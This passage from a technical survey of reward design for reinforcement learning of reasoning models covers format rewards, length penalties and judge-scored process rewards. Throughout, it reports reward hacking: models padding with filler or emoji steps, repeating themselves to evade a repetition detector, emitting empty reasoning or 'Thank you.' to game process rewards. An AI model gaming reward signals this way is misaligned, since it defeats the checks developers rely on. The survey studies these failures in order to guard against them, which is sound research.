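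Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, tested an even harsher rule. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The comparison run gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, so a correct answer outside the required box scored less than a wrong answer inside it. Llama-3.1-8B struggled with the format and wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy and the length of its reasoning fell later in the run. Reduced early exploration explains the Llama result better than the Qwen result.

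*PrAg-PO* (2026) also found that simple additive format rewards often worked best. A rule that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, meant to stop the model from trailing off into gibberish, led to early collapse. These results are compatible with *Ring-Zero*'s support for strict rules if different models can use different rules. A strict check does little harm when most rollouts already pass it, and developers can raise the pass rate beforehand. Xie and colleagues did this by ending the prompt with the opening reasoning tag, so the model had one fewer tag to produce.

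### Empty reasoning in CantoneseLLM v2

*CantoneseLLM v2* adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese, and repaired their output format before making the reward depend on it. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, the developers sampled four responses to each of 60,850 prompts. The 8B model left its reasoning block empty in 64.5% of its responses, and the 30B model did so in 13.2%.

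The models produced empty reasoning blocks before reinforcement learning began, so they had not learned to do this from a reward. The developers had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the 8B model's examples so that it could also answer without reasoning. Those examples kept the opening and closing tags, and an empty pair of tags is very easy to imitate. In one test, the model left the block empty and then reasoned its way to the right result inside the answer. A reward that only counted tags would have given these responses a full score.

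After a round of training on pairs of better and worse responses, the reasoning blocks had content again on all eight test prompts. The developers then began reinforcement learning with the reward described earlier, in which a format gate and a language multiplier scale an equal mix of the task score and the auxiliary scores. A response passes the gate only if it opens with exactly one reasoning block and that block has content. Because of the earlier empty blocks, the developers also made the gate reject a list of placeholders: "blank", "empty", "none", "na", "null" and "no reasoning". They had not measured the use of placeholders, but a single filler word is the obvious next shortcut once an empty block loses the whole reward. Even with the gate, every group of 16 contained differences in reward for the first 50 steps, so the models still had a signal to learn from.

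A similar calculation led to the language multiplier, which cuts the score of a response that reasons in standard written Chinese to a tenth. If language had instead been a fourth auxiliary score, it would have been worth one eighth of the total, while a correct answer was worth half, so the model could have given up Cantonese to get more answers right.

Once a response passes the gate, however, its reward is still a sum. The three auxiliary scores depend on the number of words typical of step-by-step reasoning, the length of the text between the reasoning and the answer, and the length of the reasoning itself. A response gets full marks on the first score if it uses three words from a list of 40, and on the third if its reasoning is 100 to 1,300 characters long. A wrong answer with the right surface features can therefore score 0.5, as much as a correct answer with none of them. The placeholder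 list blocks one-word filler but doesn't block a paragraph of filler.

### Gains from rewarding format alone

Conversely, a format reward can seem to teach the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, replacing the correctness reward with weaker ones. Their format reward gave 1 to any response with a non-empty box, whatever the box contained. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 13.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding particular wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding responses at random by 21.4.

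The team traced much of the effect to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training, and those answers were correct far more often than the rest. Training with the format reward soon raised the share to about 90%. Two interventions support this explanation. Starting each response with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. When the team gave the format reward only to responses that did not contain the word "python", the gain disappeared, but training on correct answers still helped under the same restriction.

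The effect mostly did not carry over to other model families, as Llama and OLMo models gained little from the weak rewards or got worse. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers but did worse with code than without. The format reward alone lowered its accuracy, but the same reward combined with the ban on Python raised it by 8.9 points. Such a format reward can strengthen whatever habits accompany the format, and whether that helps depends on the model's earlier training.

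Later papers disagree about why such rewards help. In a revision of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which can reinforce behaviour the model already tends to produce even when the reward carries no information. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes instead that spurious rewards, including format-only ones, make the model retrieve memorised answers. Two findings reported in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, give good reason to suspect memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. The review also cites work that found the clipping effect too small to matter and saw gains in other model families, and it treats the question as open.

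Another objection, made by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu in a 2025 essay, is that several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, inflated their gains by measuring the untrained models under unfavourable conditions. In Shao and colleagues' follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points with no training, which shows how sensitive the baseline is to the prompt.

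When a run rewards both correctness and format, a rising mathematics score does not show that the correctness reward caused the rise. An otherwise identical run with only the format reward, repeated on more than one model family, would show how much of the gain required the correctness reward.

### Gains from moving the answer

A correctness reward can also raise scores by changing the format of answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four 7-billion-parameter models, most of them from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The *SimpleRL-Zoo* reward had no format term. Lyu tested the models on multiple-choice questions from other fields and scored the same responses twice, once with programs copied from public code and once with a program that recognises a stated answer inside or outside a box. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs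 and 4.0 with the more tolerant one. In the comparisons with a clear gain, 82% of it came from answers that had moved to a place the public programs checked. When language models read the responses instead, the figure was 77%.

The share depends heavily on the scoring program and the model. It was 56% with a public scoring program that also looks for letters outside the box, and 2% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe. On mathematics, both the trained and untrained models boxed nearly all their answers, so this effect probably explains little of any gain on MATH-500.

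Changes in answer format may explain part of the recovery in *CantoneseLLM v2*. Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's benchmark average from 64.17 to 73.16, but the scoring program checks for an option letter at the start of each answer. Just before that stage, only 10% of answers were a bare letter, down from 99% before fine-tuning, and in a test on Hong Kong law 29 of 84 responses did not begin with an option letter. Some of the nine-point gain could therefore come from the model returning to a format the program can read. Scoring the stored responses with a second program would separate this effect from gains in accuracy without further training.

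## Length rewards and the main objective

A program can check length as easily as format, but a length reward conflicts with the main objective more directly than a format reward does, because a hard problem may take thousands of tokens to solve. Developers use length rewards because generating tokens takes time and money, and reasoning models often write more than they need to. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning off halfway and made it answer immediately. It still solved about three quarters of the problems it had originally got right.

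### Forms of length term

Write L for a response's length in tokens, and let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest length term is a threshold:

$$r_{\mathrm{len}} = 1 \ \text{ if } L \le \ell, \qquad 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The term has no further effect below the limit ℓ, so a response just under the limit gets as much reward from it as a 50-token response.

A linear penalty charges for every token. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, write the whole reward as

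$$R = c - \lambda L.$$

They warn that a large λ can make the model collapse into giving short wrong answers, while a small one may barely shorten its responses. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that no single penalty suits problems that need different amounts of reasoning. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 95% of the time in 500 tokens and a hard one 20% of the time in 8,000, and never succeeds by guessing. Trying earns more reward on average than giving up immediately only if λ is below 0.0019 for the easy problem and below 0.000025 for the hard one.

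A target length L* penalises answers that are too short as well as those that are too long. The triangular reward that Hammoud and colleagues used is, up to its weight,

$$r_{\mathrm{len}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|L - L^*|}{L^*}\right).$$

Other developers reserve the length term for correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the linear version:

$$R = c\,(1 - \gamma L).$$

Every wrong answer then scores zero, whatever its length.

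The sign of the length term can also depend on the question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses R = c + d(q)·L/L_max, where d(q) is −1 if short attempts at question q are more accurate than long ones, +1 if long attempts are more accurate, and 0 if they tie. The length term never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so a correct answer never scores below a wrong one. If every attempt at a question fails, short and long attempts tie, so the length term is zero and favors neither shorter nor longer answers.

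### Accuracy under a 4,000-token limit

Liu and colleagues tested a threshold of 4,000 tokens on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model for 500 steps on competition-level mathematics, with 16 rollouts per problem and a cap of 8,000 tokens. They weighted correctness and length equally.

In the 1.5B model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply. A model sacrificing accuracy for brevity would have kept its responses short, so this second decline looks more like instability than a return of the early conflict between brevity and correctness. Under GDPO, correctness kept improving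 and the longest responses kept getting shorter.

The final models answered problems from AIME 2024 with up to 32,000 tokens available. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of responses longer than 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
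| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

Both methods lowered AIME accuracy in all three models, although the smallest model lost only 0.4 points with GDPO. Accuracy mostly rose on the other four benchmarks. The 4,000-token limit mattered most on AIME. Before training, the 7B model exceeded it in 85.6% of its AIME responses but only 26.0% of its responses to the easier MATH problems.

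### Changing the weight

To make correctness the priority, Liu and colleagues kept its weight at 1 and lowered the weight on length. They then repeated the sweep with the length reward conditioned on correctness. These are the AIME results for the 7B model, again as accuracy and share over the limit:

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
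| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without conditioning, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of over-length responses by 0.2 points under GRPO and 0.6 under GDPO. A weight of 0.25 had a clearer effect, but the share was still under 5%. Accuracy under GRPO rose by about a point with each reduction, but AIME has only 30 problems, so differences that small could be chance. None of these eight runs matched the untrained model's accuracy of 55.4%.

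With conditioning, every GDPO run and three of the four GRPO runs beat the untrained model while producing far fewer long responses. Under GRPO, the share of over-length responses rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the length reward's weight fell. Under GDPO, nearly all the change came when the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.75. Liu and colleagues conclude that the looser limit did not improve accuracy under GRPO. That holds at a weight of 1, where average accuracy on the five benchmarks was 68.3% with or without conditioning, but at 0.25 the conditioned GRPO run averaged 70.6%, close to GDPO's 71.2%.

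A comparison of expected rewards helps explain why conditioning makes the weight more predictable. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability a when it writes more than 4,000 tokens and with probability b when it writes fewer. Under the plain sum, a long attempt earns a on average and a short one earns b + w, so the short attempt wins whenever w > a − b. Under the conditioned reward the short attempt earns b(1 + w), and it wins only when w > (a − b)/b. For three hypothetical problems, the short attempt wins above these weights:

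| Problem | Solved long | Solved short | Plain sum | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Medium | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Hard | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 2.00 |

With the plain sum, all four weights in the sweep favour short attempts at all three problems, so changing the weight within that range has little effect. With conditioning, the same four weights favour short attempts at the easy problem and long ones at the hard problem, while the preference on the medium problem switches from short to long as the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Lowering the weight therefore gradually increases the number of problems on which long attempts are favoured, starting with those that lose the most accuracy when the model is brief. The calculation ignores normalisation, so it describes GRPO's even progression better than GDPO's single jump.

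Adding another reward can also make responses exceed the length limit more often. Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model to write code and gave the length reward only to programs that passed every test. When they added a third reward, for code that ran without errors, the share of over-length responses on the Apps benchmark rose from 5.2% to 11.2% under GRPO and from 5.0% to 8.5% under GDPO. On the Codeforces problems, however, the share fell.

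### A weight ablation that defies its explanation

Han and colleagues report a stranger response to the weights in a 1.5B model, which they trained with five pairs of weights and tested on five mathematics benchmarks. Their method, JET, trains on three complete rollouts per problem and nine that stop early and answer from partial reasoning. The length reward goes only to correct answers and rises linearly from 0.05 for the longest correct answer in the group to 1.19 for the shortest.

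The "brevity ratio" in the table follows from their formula. It is the gap in reward between the shortest and longest correct answers, divided by the gap in reward between the longest correct answer and a wrong one. A higher ratio means a stronger incentive to be brief.

| Length weight | Correctness weight | Brevity ratio | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 58.9% | 4,765 |
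| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.74 | 62.4% | 4,547 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 61.8% | 3,243 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.20 | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.59 | 60.3% | 4,482 |

Responses were long when the length weight was either well below or well above the correctness weight. Han and colleagues call both cases reward hacking on the correctness term. They argue that when length has the lower weight, the model writes more because long reasoning is more likely to be right. When length has the higher weight, they say correctness still dominates because its reward jumps between 0 and 1, while the length reward is continuous and has a smaller range.

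The table contradicts the first half of this account. If the model wrote more because brevity had too little weight, the run with the length weight set to zero should have produced the longest responses. Its responses averaged 3,974 tokens and were shorter than those of both unbalanced runs on all five benchmarks.

The formula contradicts the second half. The length reward spans 1.14 points among correct answers, more than the one point for correctness, and a weight of 1.5 increases this to 1.71. The span doesn't depend on how similar the responses are, because the formula always gives a group's shortest correct answer the maximum and its longest the minimum. The run with the strongest incentive to be brief averaged 4,482 tokens, when it should have produced short responses.

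Another run in the same ablation, in which wrong answers could also earn the length reward, is just as hard to explain. Average response length rose to 4,658 tokens and accuracy fell to 60.2%. If the formula was otherwise unchanged, the shortest wrong answer earned more than the longest correct one, which should have encouraged short wrong answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, rewarding wrong answers for brevity did produce much shorter responses. Random variation between training runs of only 100 steps could account for some of JET's pattern, and repeating each setting several times would test this. Until then, the ablation is weak evidence that equal weights are best.

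### Shorter answers that are less often correct

In *Think Twice*, a report on the Metis-1.6 models with the same title as the paper on two-step judging, Vollmer (2026) describes a stage of reinforcement learning that encouraged short responses and also shortened them on tasks outside the training set. About 75% of the prompts were formatting and tool-calling tasks that need only a few hundred tokens. The rest were mathematics, and none were science. After 198 steps, the larger model's score on an instruction-following test had risen from 71.1% to 84.5%. But its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had fallen from 52.0% to 43.4%, and its median response there was 5.2 times shorter. Pooled accuracy on two years of AIME fell from 60% to 40%. Vollmer attributes the lower scores to the mix of tasks and plans to include science in a broader mix for Metis-1.7. A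 run with the same prompts and no length incentive would show how much the length reward contributed.

*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a forum post about two models trained on mathematics with GRPO, also found more shortcut-taking after training with a length penalty. However, the models' written reasoning became more faithful, in that they more often acknowledged using a hint in the question.

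Answers can shrink even when nothing rewards brevity. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. Its responses grew steadily shorter, and the authors say this often came at the cost of correctness. No length term was present to cause it. Their remedy penalises a wrong answer for being shorter than the shortest correct one in its group:

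$$r_{\mathrm{len}} = -\min\left(\max(L^{c}_{\min} - L,\ 0),\ P_{\max}\right) \quad \text{for wrong answers only.}$$

Here L^c_min is the length of the shortest correct answer and P_max is the largest allowed penalty. A wrong answer of length L^c_min or more gets no penalty, so padding it further does not increase the reward.

The penalty stabilised response length but had mixed effects on accuracy. Compared with the same training without the penalty, the MathVerse score rose from 41.88 to 44.52 and the MathVista score rose by 0.6 points, while scores on the other three benchmarks fell by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The average over all five was almost unchanged, at 43.05 compared with 43.06. The training reward for accuracy rose while responses were shrinking, so some of the lost text may have been unnecessary. The results don't establish that shorter responses were harming the model overall.

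### Length earned by repetition

Some developers have rewarded longer reasoning in the hope that it would be better. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo et al., 2025) used a "cosine reward" that favours short correct answers but penalises wrong answers less as they get longer, so that the model keeps trying when a problem is hard. With enough training, the model instead lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself, because extra text was the easiest way to raise its score on a question it could not solve.

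The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with this reward, with and without a penalty for repeated sequences of words. The penalty shortened the model's reasoning and improved its performance on later tests. It worked best when applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole response, presumably because the model could then learn exactly which text to avoid. When training accuracy was low, the cosine reward increased length more strongly, and the repetition penalty had to be stronger.

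*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that models exploited rewards that favour length. One alternative in the paper is to reward the number of reasoning actions in a response, up to a preset maximum. The cap limits how much a model can gain by inflating the count, but below the cap a superficial action still counts as much as a useful one.

### Penalties that wait for correctness

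Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, examined a brevity reward from the developers of the Kimi k1.5 model. It compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$\rho_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

A correct answer receives ρ, which ranges from +0.5 to −0.5. A wrong answer receives ρ if ρ is negative and 0 otherwise. Kimi's developers introduced this reward late in training, after noting that early use could do harm. Yuan and colleagues applied it from the start of training on the logic puzzles of Xie and colleagues. Responses quickly became very short, and accuracy became unstable or fell. When every attempt at a puzzle was wrong, the reward still favoured the shorter attempts, which discouraged the exploration that might have led to a solution.

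Their alternative, Short-RL, applies length pressure under three conditions. The answer must be correct. It must exceed the shortest correct answer by more than a tolerance, set at 200 tokens for the puzzles. And the accuracy of the current batch must be within five percentage points of the best so far, or the length term switches off. Its results on the puzzles, next to those of other length rewards, were:

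| Length reward | Accuracy | Average tokens during training | Tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Kimi's, added after training | 82% | 1,477 | 763 |
| Efficient | 68% | 772 | 843 |
| ThinkPrune | 76% | 832 | 793 |
| Short-RL | 93% | 889 | 535 |

Two earlier methods, Efficient and ThinkPrune, also apply their length terms only to correct answers, yet both lowered accuracy, so this condition is not always enough to preserve it. In ablations, this condition alone prevented the worst collapse, and the other two conditions made training more stable. Reducing the tolerance to zero gave the shortest responses but lowered accuracy, and leaving the length term on regardless of accuracy could also lower it.

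The 14-point gain over training with no length reward may have a second cause. While the length reward is on, a correct answer within the tolerance earns an extra 0.5 that no wrong answer can earn, which also strengthens the reward for correctness. A run with that bonus but no preference for short answers would separate the two effects. On three mathematics recipes, Short-RL changed average accuracy by +0.8, −0.1 and +1.7 points while shortening the final responses by 20% to 45%. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a related method, ASRR, which applies no penalty until the model reaches a target accuracy.

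A length reward can do harm even when only correct answers receive it. In a later stage of training, Vollmer gave a correct answer 1 point if it was no longer than the median correct answer in its group and 0.5 if it was longer. Wrong answers got 0. If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, six short and six long, the group's average reward is 0.5625. The long correct answers then have a negative advantage, so training makes them less likely, along with the wrong ones.

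Vollmer proves a general condition for this. Doubling these rewards gives 2 for a short correct answer and 1 for a long one, the same as Liu and colleagues' conditioned reward with a length weight of 1. For any length weight w, if a share p of the rollouts is correct and a share q of those is short, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + q\,w}.$$

When half the correct answers are short, a weight of 1 makes long correct answers less likely once more than two thirds of the group is correct. With a weight of 0.25, this happens only once more than 89% of the group is correct. This is another reason why lowering the weight of a conditioned term relaxes the limit gradually.

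In Vollmer's run, accuracy on GPQA Diamond reached 43.9% at step 40 and fell to 34.3% by step 78, while the median response shrank from 1,122 tokens to 676. By then the average pass rate was above 56.7%, so the easier groups had pass rates above two-thirds. Vollmer's remedy sets any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero, so that training still favours short correct answers but no longer suppresses long ones. Later runs used this rule on other kinds of task, but nobody repeated the declining run with it, so its benefit there is untested.

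*Learning When to Stop* (2025) tries to prevent such trade-offs by centring the length term so that it averages zero across the correct answers in a group. The group's total reward can then rise only if accuracy rises. But training still compares the rollouts within the group. If short and long correct answers score 1.25 and 0.75 and are equally common, the long ones fall below the group's average once more than 75% of rollouts are correct.

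### What the conflicting results have in common

A length reward does not always reduce accuracy. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping* (Wei Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method that adjusts to problem difficulty raised AIME 2024 accuracy by 5.3 points while using 64% fewer tokens. Han and colleagues tested released models from the same project and found smaller benefits, with AIME gains of 1.3 and 1.4 points and about 35% fewer tokens. On easy GSM8K problems, those models' responses were more than twice as long as before.

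Much of the disagreement comes down to what the length term does when correctness cannot separate the attempts at a problem:

| Attempts at a problem | Brevity reward for all answers | Brevity reward for correct answers only | Bonus for long wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Favours short failures | No effect | Favours padding |
| All correct | Favours short solutions | Favours short solutions | No effect |

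The first row covers Yuan and colleagues' early use of Kimi's reward and the repetition that Yeo and colleagues saw. The same effect probably also contributed to the early dip in Liu and colleagues' runs. Conditioning on correctness helped those runs so much because it removes the pressure towards short failures.

Conditioning the brevity reward leaves the second row unchanged. On problems the model always solves, the brevity reward still acts alone, and GRPO's normalization cancels its weight. The model can then carry this habit of brevity over to harder problems, as may have happened with the Metis models. A tolerance or a threshold limits the pressure, since neither rewards further cuts once answers are short enough. Short-RL's accuracy switch also turns the pressure off when accuracy starts to fall.

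The JET ablation remains an exception, because its reward already included the correctness condition and its lengths still did not follow the weights. Gulhane and Indurthi saw answers shrink without any length reward. Developers can look for the cause in their own runs by recording response length separately for problems on which all, some or none of the rollouts succeed. If responses shorten first on problems the model never solves, the length term is probably rewarding failure. If they shorten first on problems it always solves, the model may only be dropping unnecessary text, and developers can check accuracy on harder problems to see whether it is also losing reasoning it needs.

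## Rewards for reasoning scored by a judge

A program can't tell whether reasoning is sound, so developers who want to reward sound reasoning use a model as a judge. They do this partly to get denser feedback. A correctness check gives a single verdict on a response of thousands of tokens, and when every rollout in a group fails, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Developers also use judges for tasks whose answers a program can't check, such as answering a patient's question, and because they want to stop rewarding right answers that the policy reached by guessing or by ignoring part of the question. But the policy may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, and in several experiments it did so while getting worse at the task.

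### Who does the scoring

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built one from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a score, then training it on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, generated labels without human annotators. They had a second model finish the solution eight times from the end of each step, and labelled the step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. This method only tests whether the problem is still solvable from that point, so a pointless step can be labelled correct as easily as a useful one.

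A general language model can instead apply a *rubric*, a list of written criteria. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chaining the Evidence* for agents that answer questions by searching the web. Each question describes its answer through a chain of facts, which a language model splits into separate statements before training. A judge model counts a statement as satisfied only if the agent's final response names the people or things involved, cites pages that support the statement, and connects it to the answer through other supported statements. The rubric score is the share of statements satisfied. In a manual check of 164 verdicts on whether the cited pages supported a statement, the judge was right 95.1% of the time.

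The policy can also judge itself. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists self-reward as a separate category from model-based and rule-based rewards. The majority-vote reward in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* is a similar but simpler method, since the policy's own answers determine what counts as right. Self-judging needs no second model, but if the current policy does the scoring, each update also changes the judge.

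### From step scores to one reward

Let s_k be the score of step k, and let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gao and colleagues added up the step scores:

$$R = w_c\,c + w_s\sum_k s_k$$

The weights were w_c = 5 and w_s = 1. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with the lowest step score. The table compares the two rules on hypothetical solutions that have three real steps, with or without eight filler steps that score 0.9 each. A correct answer adds 5 points under both rules.

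| Solution | Scores of the real steps | Reward with the sum | Reward with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Correct, with filler | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 14.8 | 5.8 |
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, with filler | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 9.1 | 0.2 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, each filler step adds 0.9, and the padded wrong solution earns more than the short correct one. Filler earns nothing if the reward is the minimum step score, because an extra step can never raise the minimum.

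The rule also decides which steps get the credit. Under the sum, each step gets credit for its own score and for all the scores after it. Under the minimum, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get zero. Cheng and colleagues approximate this by transforming the scores before an ordinary summation:

$$\tilde s_k = \frac{e^{-s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}\; s_k$$

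As T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. At T = 0.1, the value used in the paper, this is only approximately true. In the example, filler would still raise the correct solution's step reward from 0.84 to 0.88, but no amount of filler could raise it above 0.9.

A judge that gives every rollout in a group the same score adds nothing to the training signal, as with any reward term that doesn't vary within the group. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) points out this risk for judges that are prompted instead of trained. Ties can also be partial. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the example of eight rollouts, of which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. GRPO would give each of the six an advantage of +0.47 and the rollout that scored 0 an advantage of −2.56, so the model would learn mostly to avoid that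 one bad response.

Normalising a judge's scores separately from other rewards helps when the scores cluster. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) does this with a judge that rates the reasoning's faithfulness to the input text from 1 to 5, and gives the judge's score a weight of 0.2 alongside a reward for correctness.

### Summed step scores in 2024

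Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO that uses a second trained network to estimate the baseline. They compared several rewards by accuracy on the MATH benchmark:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.90% |
| Correctness only | 30.58% |
| Correctness + learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% |
| Correctness + summed step scores (after one epoch) | 11.16% |
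| Correctness + clipped step scores | 30.30% |
| Correctness + differences between step scores | 30.68% |
| Correctness + clipped differences | 31.44% |

The learned score for the whole solution made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the correctness check already establishes. When the step scores were summed, the model pursued them instead of the main objective. It wrote more and more short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, until some consisted of a single word or an emoji.

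In the example that Gao and colleagues print, the process reward model scored the nonsense steps at 0.12 to 0.20, against more than 0.9 for the opening steps. These low scores were still positive, so at 0.15 per step, 34 nonsense steps would add up to more than the 5 points for a correct answer. Much of the problem therefore came from adding up the scores, and a better judge that still gave small positive scores to useless steps would have left the same loophole.

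Both repairs limit the total reward from the step scores. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and turns any positive result into zero, so good steps get no reward and bad ones get a negative reward. The other repair rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. These differences add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow. With both repairs, the step scores raised accuracy by less than a point over rewarding correctness alone. Normalising the scores without limiting the total only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.66% after two epochs and 12.36% after five.

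A limit on the total is not always enough, since the prediction reward that ruined Wang's household agents had one too.

### The worst step and a few checked answers

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One version of the training used only correctness, another used only the process reward with the minimum rule, and a third mixed the two. In the mixture, all the problems had process rewards, but only a random tenth of them, about 800, had answers to check. The tenth is a share of the problems and says nothing about the weight of either reward. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

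| Model | Untrained | Correctness only | Process reward only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

When the sum replaced the minimum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without the checked answers. By step 80, the model's average score had dropped to around 30%, below that of the untrained model. It had learned to write the introductory thinking that scored well and leave out the solution, which could lose points.

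With the minimum, the process term raised accuracy. Runs that included it also needed only about 30% as many steps as the correctness-only run to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, which is good evidence for the argument from denser feedback. The best-known result, 53.3%, is less reliable than it looks, because 4.5 points of the mixture's five-point lead over correctness alone come from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems on which the mixture solved nine more. The leads in the other two models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, depend much less on that benchmark.

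The figures also come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show what happened later in training. When the process reward was the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to exploit it at step 270. Process rewards rose while correctness fell sharply, and responses shrank to "Thank you." or to nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model scores each step from left to right, so the scores don't reflect that no solution follows. The minimum rule may add to the problem, since every further step can lower the score.

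The checked answers in the mixture prevented this only up to a point. When the team doubled the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first sign of trouble. The model had started to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. Giving no reward to responses flagged by a repetition detector didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

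*Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes the same split between score and accuracy in policies trained on process rewards alone, whose scores became nearly perfect while their accuracy stagnated. The paper attributes 43% of the gain in reward to changes in style. These experiments show why developers keep a correctness reward alongside a judge whenever they can.

### Changing the judge's weight

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of their rubric beside a correctness reward. With α as the weight and ρ as a rollout's rubric score divided by the best in its group, the reward is

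$$R = c\,\big[(1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\rho\big],$$

so a wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent documents it. The team first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on example searches and then trained it on 2,234 questions. The table gives accuracy on four search benchmarks. In the last row, wrong answers could earn the rubric reward too:

| Rubric weight | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | Average |
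|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 41.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.1 | 13.0% | 18.0% | 46.0% | 46.3% | 30.8% |
| 0.3 | 17.5% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 50.2% | 36.6% |
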